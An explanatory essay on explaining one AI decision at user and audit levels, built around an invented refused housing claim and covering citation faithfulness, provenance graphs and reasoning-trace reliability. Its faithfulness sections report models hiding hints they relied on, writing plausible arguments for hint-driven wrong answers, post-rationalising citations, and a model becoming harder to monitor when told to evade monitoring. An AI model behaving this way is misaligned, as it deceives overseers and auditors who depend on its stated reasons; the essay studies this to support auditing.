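# Explaining one AI decision at several levels of detail, for end users and for auditors

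## Explaining one AI decision to different readers

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system reached one outcome and not another. Readers need different amounts of detail. A person whose claim for public support has failed usually wants a sentence or two on what counted against the claim and whether they can do anything about it. An auditor, who has to verify the decision, wants the rules, the figures and every step between them. If people write the two explanations separately, they may well disagree, so the obvious design is to save one record of the system's working as it decides and produce both explanations from that.

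Systems rarely save everything they process when making a decision. Anyone who writes a summary later can't recover what wasn't saved, and readers can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Even when the record is complete, a short summary has to leave most of it out, and it can mislead readers about why the decision was made even if every statement in it is accurate.

### Progressive disclosure in interface design

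Progressive disclosure means showing a short account first and letting the reader open more detail. The practice comes from the design of computer screens, where the detail was commands and settings, and the problem was that there were too many of them.

An early case is the Star, a personal computer for office professionals that Xerox announced in April 1981. In the retrospective *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of the computer's designers recall that they had pictured occasional users who wanted to get their work done and had no interest in computers. Yet everything in a Star document had adjustable properties, such as a character's typeface and size or a paragraph's indents and alignment. The designers put these on property sheets, forms that appeared when the user selected an object and pressed a key. Each sheet showed only the selected object's properties. The search command worked similarly.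 *The star user interface* (1982), by Smith, Irby and colleagues, describes a form with a box for the text to find and a switch marked CHANGE IT. Boxes for the replacement text appeared only once the user turned the switch on.

The 1989 retrospective states the rule most plainly, saying that detail should stay hidden until users ask for it or need to see it. It acknowledges that this depends on assuming in advance which settings people will seldom change.

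Star's designers also limited what the interface could hide. Smith and colleagues list both progressive disclosure and the display of all the selected object's properties among the virtues of property sheets. The designers also noticed that a correct display could leave the user unaware of what produced it. A line of text might be positioned by a margin, an indent, tabs or spaces, which all looked the same on the screen, and the difference showed only when someone inserted a word and the line moved. Star therefore let users switch on a separate view of the underlying structure. Similarly, two claims can be rejected with identical letters for quite different reasons, and the difference shows when somebody tries to change the result.

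Experiments with an early word processor suggest that withholding functions helps beginners. In *Blocking learner error states in a training-wheels system*, Carroll and Carrithers disabled functions of a commercial word processor that beginners seldom need but can easily select by mistake. Learning became more efficient in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning by the book. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen treats the pair's 1984 work as the classic evidence for progressive disclosure. He adds that users of the unrestricted system spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible. However, this work supports only withholding functions at first, not revealing them on request, because beginners who chose a disabled function just got a message that it was not available.

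Apple also adopted progressive disclosure. Its 1992 interface guidelines had a section on it, and Apple still uses the small "disclosure triangle" that unfolds further content. The most familiar example is probably the Mac print dialog, which offers a few choices and a Show Details button that reveals the rest.

Nielsen's case for hiding options rests partly on Hick's law (1952), under which the time a person takes to choose among *n* equally likely options grows with log₂(*n* + 1). Cutting a screen from 30 options to 3 reduces that logarithm from about 5 bits to 2, a fall of about 60 per cent. Nielsen grants that this covers only the time spent deciding. The law applies even less to explanations, because someone reading a refusal has no menu to choose from and wants to find out whether the reason holds.

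Designers have still applied progressive disclosure to AI. Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed it for explaining intelligent systems, after two studies suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first. Nielsen recommends that an AI answer open with the verdict in one short paragraph and keep the reasoning and sources behind controls. He notes that chatbots already collapse their "thinking" under a triangle icon. The term also refers to loading instructions into AI agents in stages, as in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, but that use concerns what a model reads rather than what a person does.

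Progressive disclosure works differently for AI explanations than for software settings. A Star property sheet, once open, shows the setting itself, but a reader who opens the detail beneath a short explanation finds a different text, which may or may not support the short one. Nielsen also insists that the basic and advanced layers of a program serve the same people, because an expert is mostly an ordinary user with a rare task. A claimant and an auditor are separate people, often with separate access rights, and the claimant may be unable to open the detailed explanation.

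Users take an item's presence on the first screen as a sign that it is important, according to an earlier Nielsen column, as reported in the blog digest *Progressive Disclosure by Jakob Nielsen (Usability Expert)*. On a settings screen, this inference helps steer beginners to the features they are likely to want. Someone who reads a one-sentence refusal will probably make the same inference and assume that whatever the sentence leaves out did not matter much.

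### The basic terms

These systems are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its output piece by piece, each time predicting what should come next. Some models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

An artefact is one item saved from the decision process. It may be a citation of a rule or document, a calculation, or a rationale, which is a reason for a step, stated in words. Anyone can check a calculation by running it again, which isn't possible with a rationale. The record is all the artefacts saved for one decision and the links between them, such as the link from a total to the payslips used to calculate it.

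The full reasoning is everything that went into the decision, whether or not the system saved it. It includes the whole reasoning trace and the numerical operations inside the model, most of which are never expressed in words. Any record therefore holds only part of the reasoning. The system's designers chose which part to keep, usually before anyone knew what would matter in a later dispute.

A level of explanation is an account of the decision at a given degree of detail. The user-level explanation is a short account for the person who uses the system or the person the decision affects. The audit-level explanation is a detailed account for someone who must verify the decision. Both may mention a decisive step, which is a step that would have changed the decision if its result had been different.

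### An invented case: the refused housing claim

In this invented case, a woman claims housing support and a system built on a language model refuses her claim. Rule 4(a) sets an income limit of 2,000 a month. Under rule 4(b), overtime counts as income if it recurs. The record also contains three of her payslips, for 1,850, 1,900 and 2,430. The last includes 480 of overtime.

One month of overtime does not show whether overtime recurs, so the system had to make an assumption. The recorded rationale is "overtime treated as recurring, since nothing says otherwise". With overtime included, the payslips total 6,180, and 6,180 / 3 = 2,060, which is over the limit.

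Without the overtime they add up to 5,700. The average is then 5,700 / 3 = 1,900, and the claim succeeds. The overtime raises the monthly average by 160, and the claim fails by 60. Treating the overtime as recurring therefore changes the outcome. It is also the only step in the record that rests on an assumption, since the rest is reading documents and dividing by three.

The model's reasoning trace also contained a remark that last year's payslips show no overtime. The system did not save this remark, and last year's payslips are not in the record either.

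The claimant receives one sentence:

> We have refused your claim because your average income over three months was 2,060 a month, which is above the limit of 2,000.

The auditor receives a page:

| Step | Content | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The income limit is 2,000 a month: rule 4(a) | Citation |
| 2 | Overtime counts as income if it recurs: rule 4(b) | Citation |
| 3 | Payslips of 1,850, 1,900 and 2,430, the last including 480 of overtime | Citation |
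| 4 | "Overtime treated as recurring, since nothing says otherwise" | Rationale |
| 5 | (1,850 + 1,900 + 2,430) / 3 = 6,180 / 3 = 2,060 | Calculation |
| 6 | 2,060 is over 2,000, so the claim fails | Outcome |

Every item in both accounts is true in the sense that it matches the record. The limit is 2,000, the payslips average 2,060, and step 4 on the auditor's page repeats the system's saved rationale word for word.

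The claimant's sentence leaves out the overtime. She can check the average against her payslips, find that it is right, and conclude that there is nothing to dispute. But she could dispute whether a single month of overtime recurs, and she is probably the person best placed to settle that, because she knows what she earned last year. The sentence is a plain case of omission, because the source contains the overtime. It is arguably also a distortion, because it leads her to believe that her ordinary pay is too high, which the record does not support. The sentence "We counted your 480 of overtime as regular income, which put you over the limit" would have included the overtime and been shorter than the one she got.

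The overtime assumption should go on the first layer, although advice from interface design conflicts on this. Nielsen wants designers to divide the layers by frequency of use, and if few claims involve overtime, a general template for refusals would leave the assumption off the first layer. He also suggests that an AI answer keep its caveats about confidence one tap deeper. But he allows no exceptions to the rule that decision-critical information belongs on the first layer, and his example of a breach is a shop that reveals a $24.99 shipping fee at the fifth step of the checkout. The overtime assumption is a caveat, but the rule should take priority because the assumption is also critical to the decision. Hiding it would spare the claimant a few words, but she may lose the support as a result.

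The auditor is better off, though by less than the length of the page suggests. Step 4 states the assumption, and anyone who subtracts 480 from the sum at step 5 will find that the claim then succeeds, although the page leaves that subtraction to the reader. The auditor cannot tell from the page that the rationale is wrong about the evidence. According to the rationale, there is no evidence against recurring overtime, but last year's payslips are evidence against it, though not conclusive. The model noted this in its reasoning trace, but the record omits the note, so the page accurately quotes a mistaken statement.

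A better writer could fix the claimant's sentence from the record alone, because the record contains both the overtime and the rationale. But the missing remark is in neither account, and no one can recover it from the record. It will emerge only if the auditor thinks to ask for last year's payslips, or if the claimant learns that overtime was the issue and sends them in.

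## Citations, calculations and rationales as a retained record

The refused housing claim had correct citations and a correct division, but one of its rationales was wrong. Errors in other decisions will probably also be in the rationales, because a checker (any person or program that tests the record) can test a citation or a calculation far more thoroughly than a reason given in words.

### Citations

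Systems that cite documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection and passes the best matches to the language model, which writes its answer from them. Some systems instead write the answer first and then look for documents that agree with it. In both cases the designers can save the link between a statement and its source. They would do well to save the cited passage too, since governments amend rules and web pages disappear.

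A checker who looks up a cited source may find that it does not exist, or that it exists but does not support the statement. The first problem is easier to establish because it doesn't require reading the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as distinct failures and notes that existing benchmarks for research systems test whether sources support the statements, but not whether the cited web addresses exist.

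Researchers score support with two rates. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources support. Suppose a draft explanation of the housing refusal made four statements with five citations:

| Statement | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The income limit is 2,000 a month | Rule 4(a) | Yes |
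| The income limit is 2,000 a month | Rule 4(b) | No |
| Overtime counts as income if it recurs | Rule 4(b) | Yes |
| One month's pay included 480 of overtime | Third payslip | Yes |
| The claimant's overtime recurs | Third payslip | No |

Three of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 3/4, or 75 per cent. Deleting the last citation would raise precision to 3/4 without making the explanation any better supported, so evaluators report both rates.

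Neither rate accounts for how much a statement matters. The one unsupported statement here is the decisive one, and adding ten correctly cited sentences about the rules would raise recall to 13/14, about 93 per cent, while leaving that statement unsupported. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. Someone asked a model how long a character in a novel spent in a coma. The answer had citations for the word "novel" and the book's title, but none for "three months".

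Wallat and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the system used the source it cites. They call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or learned it in training and then picked a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation.

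Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to work with retrieved documents, for post-rationalisation. They gave it real search questions with five documents each and collected the short phrases to which it attached citations, such as "Emperor penguin". Then they added each phrase to the end of another document and asked again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random, in 57 per cent when the model had rated it relevant but left it uncited, and in 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else.

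The two higher figures are harder to interpret than the first, because adding the missing phrase to a document already on the subject may make that document support the statement. The test also covers only one model, from 2024, and depends on the assumption that the added text leaves the model's internal process otherwise unchanged, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they did not verify. The test does show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the document. No experiment is needed for systems that attach citations after writing the answer, because the documents played no part in producing it.

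A claimant may not care whether the system actually used the rule it cites, provided that the letter states the rule correctly, but an auditor should. If the housing system had learned an income limit in training and cited rule 4(a) only because the figure matched, it might keep applying the old limit after the rule changed. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the relevant information in the cited document and checking whether the answer or its basis changes. The auditor could raise the limit to 2,100 in a test copy of rule 4(a) and run the claim again. If the system still refused the claim, it would not be using the rule it cites.

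Support alone is hard to achieve. Recent audits have mainly examined deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems, and that large fractions of statements lacked support in the systems' own listed sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites two other benchmarks. On one from 2025, accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On the other, from 2026, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the figures don't show a trend, and newer models may do better.

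Part of the trouble is that these systems split the work among several agents (model-driven programs that each handle part of a task), which pass findings along. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares the result to a game of telephone. The paper scores each agent against its own inputs, which makes it possible to trace an error in the final report to the agent that introduced it. In the two systems built on stronger models, most of the errors were wrong citations by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The system built on smaller models invented content at every stage. Such tracing requires a record of what each agent received, which the finished report doesn't contain.

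### Calculations

Calculations are the easiest artefacts to capture. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records them. A programmer adds a one-line marker to a function, and the software then logs the inputs and outputs each time the function runs. A similar wrapper around the language model logs each prompt and response, together with the model's name and settings.

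A checker who reruns a saved function on the saved inputs should get the same result. Repeating a call to a language model is less conclusive, because the model may word its response differently or reach another answer. It also matters whether a program did the arithmetic or the model merely wrote it out. If the housing system passed three payslips to an averaging function, the log shows what the computer did. If the model wrote "6,180 / 3 = 2,060", a checker can confirm that the equation is true but not that the model arrived at the figure by dividing.

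Re-running the calculation also lets an auditor check what would have happened with other inputs. The housing claim succeeds if the three months' pay totals no more than 6,000. Ordinary pay accounts for 5,700 of that, so an auditor can work out from the record in a minute that the refusal depends on counting more than 300 of the 480 in overtime.

But a correct sum can have the wrong inputs. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a setting where a program can check every step. They trained small language models (124 million parameters) on synthetic school maths problems. The problem generator also records which quantities each step should use. The checker tests whether a model's trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the recorded inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity.

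In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21. A trace that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, and only a checker that has the list of inputs can detect the mistake. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in the training data, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only the check on inputs. Far larger commercial models may make this error less often, but a checker that only repeats the arithmetic will miss it whichever model produced the trace.

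No generator supplies such a list for a housing claim, so the auditor has to derive it from the rules. Whether the 480 belonged in the sum depends on the rationale at step 4.

### Rationales and the hint test

A system gets its rationales from the model, either by copying sentences from the reasoning trace or by asking the model to give a reason for each step. A checker can compare a rationale with the other artefacts and may find a contradiction. But a rationale can be sensible and consistent with every document in the record without being the reason for the outcome.

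The property in question is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what in fact produced the output. Nobody can read it off the text, because training rewards useful text without guaranteeing that it describes the model's computation. Researchers therefore plant a cause of their own and see whether the model reports it. This is the hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which now usually runs as follows:

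1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, having added a hint that points to one of the options.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option. The questions were otherwise identical, so the hint very probably caused the change.
4. They read the reasoning trace in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

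The score is the number of traces that acknowledge the hint divided by the number of answers that the hint changed. It measures only whether models leave out a cause the researchers already know about, so a model with a perfect score could still be omitting other causes.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some of their hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially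 longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in an environment that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings they disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote an argument that the wrong answer was right. A system that saved such an argument as its rationale would record a detailed, plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the outcome.

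Both of the original models date from early 2025, and later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models, most of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user.

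Small differences between models in this test probably mean little. Young reports that three methods of deciding whether a trace counts as an acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. But the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large for the choice of method to explain, so a record of rationales may be much more trustworthy with one model than with another.

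The hint test puts the hint in the question, whereas a system that decides claims gets most of its information from files and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. They wrote scenarios on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and added information about the user's leanings. They put this information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request the model makes to another program). They presented it either as a plain summary of the user's views or as raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

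They then asked whether the trace records a decision to tailor the answer to those views. This is stricter than asking whether the trace mentions them, since a model can note a preference in passing and follow it throughout without ever stating that it will. The outcome that should worry an auditor is an answer that follows the preference with no such decision on record. Its rate is

> unrecorded following = F × (1 − R)

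where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and R is the share of those answers whose trace records the decision. If half of all answers follow the preference and a fifth of those have the decision on record, the rate is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between tool-supplied and user-supplied information ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. Gema and colleagues used one language model to judge the traces and a second to check the first. The second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main findings were the same.

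A housing system receives payslips through tools and in raw form, the combination in which the models in the study recorded the least about what influenced them. The study was about political and ethical leanings, not evidence about income, so applying its result here is a guess. If it does apply, the rationales in a benefits record will tend to leave out influences from the documents that decide the claims.

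### When a written trace is more reliable

Defenders of reasoning traces reasonably object that the hint test is too easy to require a trace. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a hint attached without any reasoning, so its trace may play no part in the answer. If a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the model has to use the steps in its trace to reach the answer. Anthropic concedes that the questions in its own experiments did not require a written trace, and says that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

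Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that belonged to entirely different problems. The models wrote irrelevant steps but still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, though their accuracy fell to about 20 per cent at fifteen operations. Models trained on traces with a tenth of the words in each sentence shuffled did almost as well as normally trained models even on the longest problems, yet none of their traces passed the checker. A trace can therefore help a model without being a valid derivation that an auditor could follow.

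The reply is strongest when the written steps are a program. Lyu and colleagues, whose method Young describes, have the model translate a question into code and then run the code to get the answer, so the recorded steps are the steps that ran. This works only for questions that can be expressed as code, such as the housing average. A model could not translate "Does this overtime recur?" without putting its own assumption into the program.

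The housing claim is also an easy task, because the model only has to add up three payslips and compare the total with one threshold. A capable model could probably refuse the claim without writing anything down, so the reply offers the least protection in the kind of routine decision that public bodies would want to automate.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint, from what the observer can see. A trace can be good enough for such predictions even if it is an incomplete account of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that observers did much better with the trace than with actions and final answers alone, and that models which reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. It found no material decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning, the stage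 of training that rewards successful answers, at the scale OpenAI was then using.

Results published nine months later were less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, states that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A housing office would not give such instructions, but anyone who plans to rely on saved traces cannot assume that the next model's will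 be as informative as the current one's.

### Choosing which rationales to keep

Reasoning traces run to hundreds of steps, so the designers of a record usually keep a selection. A person, or more often another model, has to choose the steps that mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reader can identify those steps from the text.

They measured a step's importance by restarting the model many times just before the step and just after it. If V is the share of runs that reach the original answer from the point before the step, and Q the share that reach it from the point after, the step's importance is

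> A = Q − V

The model made two similar-looking remarks in its reasoning for a competition geometry problem. Wondering whether it had made an error in the problem setup did not change its chance of reaching the final answer, but wondering whether the error was in the coordinates of point A uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements allow. Du and colleagues trained judges specifically for this task, which improved results mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. For correct responses, even the trained judges recovered little of the available signal. The experiments used small models on mathematics problems, and the judges were models rather than people, so a caseworker reading a benefits decision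 might do better. Even so, a record made by picking out the sentences that look important will probably omit some decisive steps and include others that changed nothing.

The measurement would work on a housing claim, but it would require running the model many times per step. An auditor could repeatedly restart the system from just before it wrote "overtime treated as recurring" and count how often it then refused the claim. This is possible only if the system saved the trace, because the auditor needs the text up to that point.

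### Linking the artefacts

Besides the artefacts themselves, a reader needs to know which one led to which. The usual starting point is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing how something came to be. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

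PROV uses named relations to connect entities and activities. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another if the earlier one affected it in some way. Derivation requires more than use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting activity used the paint, but the picture was not derived from it. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

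The housing record makes a small graph of this kind. Activities stand in brackets, everything else is an entity, and the arrows follow the order of events:

```
 rule 4(b)       three payslips
     |              |      |
     v              v      |
  (assess the overtime)    |
            |              |
            v              |
   "overtime treated       |
     as recurring"         |
            |              |
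            v              v
         (average the income)
                  |
                  v
            2,060 a month       rule 4(a)
                  |                 |
                  v                 v
              (compare with the limit)
                         |
                         v
                      refusal
```

The system is the agent for all three activities. PROV also has a relation for acting on another's behalf, which would connect the system to the public body that runs it. An auditor who follows the arrows backwards from the refusal reaches the income figure and then the rationale, and can see that the rationale is based only on rule 4(b) and the three payslips.

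Souza and colleagues extended PROV to AI agents. In their scheme, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use is an activity linked to its inputs and outputs. Each model call is also an activity, linked to the prompt and model it used and the response it generated. They demonstrated the scheme on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer and every choice feeds into the next. An engineer who finds a fault can follow the graph back to the prompt or reading where it began. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

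In a housing system built this way, a model call would assess the overtime, and the graph would store the exact prompt and response. The graph would include the remark about last year's payslips only if the logged response included the reasoning trace, which some providers show only in shortened form.

Even a complete graph can make a decision look better supported than it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The housing graph correctly includes an arrow from the payslips to "overtime treated as recurring", because the model read the payslips and wrote the rationale from them. But a single month of overtime doesn't support the conclusion that overtime recurs. This arrow looks the same as the one from the payslips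 to the average, which the payslips fully support.

They propose recording support and contradiction as separate relations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that, for research agents, PROV needs additional links between each claim and its evidence, and that these links should reveal contradictions. Someone then has to judge each link. On the housing graph, a reviewer trying to mark the link from the payslips to the rationale as "supports" would have had to ask what one month of overtime proves.

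A link's reliability also depends on whether software or the model created it. A software log showing that the averaging function received the figure 2,430 records an event, but a link based on the model's report that it relied on rule 4(b) is only as reliable as any other rationale. Wang and colleagues propose recording how each link was created and how well the records are protected against later alteration. They found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed.

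### What systems normally do not save

Unless the law obliges them to keep more, designers tend to save only the sources, the final figures and a reason for each step. They discard most of what the model wrote along the way, including abandoned attempts, in which the model tries one reading of a rule, finds a difficulty and starts again. Du and colleagues found that steps in which a model handles its own uncertainty were among those most likely to matter in correct responses, yet such steps look like waste, and an editor tidying the trace into a clean argument would cut them first.

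A program that saves only the steps linked to the outcome would also drop passing remarks, such as the housing model's remark about last year's payslips, which no later step refers to. Yet an auditor may need an unused observation like this because it shows that the system had contrary evidence and set it aside.

Keeping the whole trace would preserve both and allow further questions. OpenAI experimented with asking a model about its reasoning after it had answered, with the original prompt and trace still available to it. Observers then found it easier to tell what the model had done, though the improvement was smaller when they saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. These preliminary results suggest that an auditor could ask the housing system whether it had seen any evidence about earlier overtime, if the trace had been kept.

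Even a full trace leaves out the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used activations to estimate when a model settles on its answer. At each step of the trace, they converted the activations into a probability for the correct answer, counted the model as committed once that probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the written text had reached the answer. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the estimate and the text agreed at only 61.9 per cent of steps on average.

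In the most common mismatch, 58 per cent of those detected, the model kept writing out its deliberation after the internal signal had stopped moving. Replacing such passages with unrelated text barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. The signal is a proxy that tracks one answer's probability, so it may miss other ways the later text contributes. But if the finding is roughly right, some of the reasoning in a saved trace comes after the decision it appears to lead up to. An auditor would need the model's activations to identify those parts, and an organisation that uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only text.

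## What end users and auditors need from an explanation

How much of a saved record to show someone depends mainly on what they need to do with it. It also depends on what they have a right to see, because a record may contain a company's secrets or another person's payslips.

### Two readers and their tasks

End users have to decide whether to rely on the output, correct a fact behind it, or appeal. They include people who have never used the system themselves, such as a claimant whose claim was refused. Auditors check whether the output was right by verifying a single decision, trying to reproduce it, and looking for patterns across many decisions.

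An end user can often make a good decision from a very short explanation. The housing claimant needs to know that counting her overtime made the claim fail, and where to send last year's payslips. She can then see that she has grounds for an appeal, and the rule numbers would not change her decision.

An auditor needs the whole record to verify the refusal, and also the exact prompt and the model's version and settings to reproduce it. To look for patterns, they need many records in the same format. One record shows that the system treated a single month's overtime as recurring, but only a large set can show whether it does so for everyone. The set has to include successful claims, because an auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the system treated the same evidence more leniently for other claimants.

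Even a long explanation may therefore not meet an auditor's needs. An auditor looking for patterns across a thousand claims would find a table with a row for each claim and a column for assumptions more useful than a page of fluent prose about each one.

### Readers who do some of both

A caseworker who must sign each refusal is an end user, since she decides whether to rely on the system's output. But her signature is also a check on the system, so she does part of the auditor's job, in perhaps two minutes. The sentence written for the claimant would not be enough for that. She needs the assumption and the evidence for it at the top of her screen, and the rest of the record one click away.

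A claimant's lawyer wants to appeal, like the client, but must verify the decision to do so. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard, classes lawyers and expert witnesses as experts who draw on information meant for several other groups. A lawyer should see both the short and the long account, because a discrepancy between them may be the best argument for the appeal. But lawyers act on their clients' rights, so if the claimant may see only the short account, her lawyer will probably need a court order to get the long one.

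A journalist looks for patterns, as an auditor does, but has no right to see anyone's file. A description of the system helps a journalist, as do totals such as how many refusals depended on overtime.

The caseworker and the lawyer both need the detailed account, but the caseworker can simply open it. Designers would do better to decide separately what a reader sees first, based on the reader's task, and how much detail the reader may see, based on their rights. Raman, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for banks in *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models*. Software would keep a detailed trace of each output and show each reader only the parts they are entitled to see, with every statement linked to its evidence. Raman and colleagues warn that this selection may omit contributions that look weak but have large consequences. The paper is a research agenda from JPMorgan,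 and its proposal is untested.

### Reasons for showing less

People have limited time, and most know little about how these systems work, so it makes sense to give a short account first. But this doesn't justify withholding the rest from someone who asks. A reader who asks for more has decided to spend the time, and one who can't follow the detail can take it to an adviser.

Trade secrets are a reason to withhold some information from a person who asks for an explanation. A company that sells credit scores may lose business if competitors learn its formula, and companies that sell reasoning models hide the models' traces partly to prevent copying. But the reason for one person's result is rarely a trade secret. In the housing case, the income limit and the overtime rule are public, and the claimant can learn how the system applied them without seeing the vendor's prompts.

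Records also contain other people's data, such as a partner's income or a landlord's letter. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a talking teddy bear whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Blacking out a few details usually solves this privacy problem, unless the evidence is itself a comparison with other people.

The remaining reason is gaming, in which applicants change their behaviour to get the result they want. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the UK government's guidance for public bodies that publish descriptions of their algorithms, mentions fraud detection, where a dishonest user might learn to avoid triggering a warning. It suggests that organisations can usually manage the risk by limiting technical detail while still explaining how the tool fits into the decision.

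The argument that explanations help people game a system is strong when the system relies on signals that applicants can easily fake, but weak when the system measures what the rule is about. A claimant who learns that recurring overtime counts might work less overtime, but then her income really is lower and the rule entitles her to support. Even in a fraud case, a person who loses a benefit has to know the allegation to answer it, so an organisation should hide at most how it detected the pattern.

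| Reason | Justifies a shorter first account? | Justifies withholding detail from the person affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited time or knowledge | Yes | No |
| Trade secrets | Only by leaving out the secret | Sometimes, for the secret itself |
| Other people's data | Only by leaving out their details | Sometimes, for those details |
| Gaming | Only by leaving out detection methods | Sometimes, for detection methods |

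None of these is a good reason to withhold detail from an official auditor who has a duty of confidentiality.

When an organisation withholds information, it should say so. The UK guidance recommends publishing a description with some fields redacted, and a brief explanation of why, rather than publishing nothing. The same practice would suit individual decisions. A claimant who reads "we have withheld one item about another person" knows that she can challenge the omission.

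### IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the IEEE 7001-2021 standard in March 2022. The standard covers robots and software such as chatbots and medical recommendation systems, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Level 0 means little or no transparency.

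The table shortens the levels for two of these groups. The users' levels follow *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), and the investigators' levels follow the version for robots of the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
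| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

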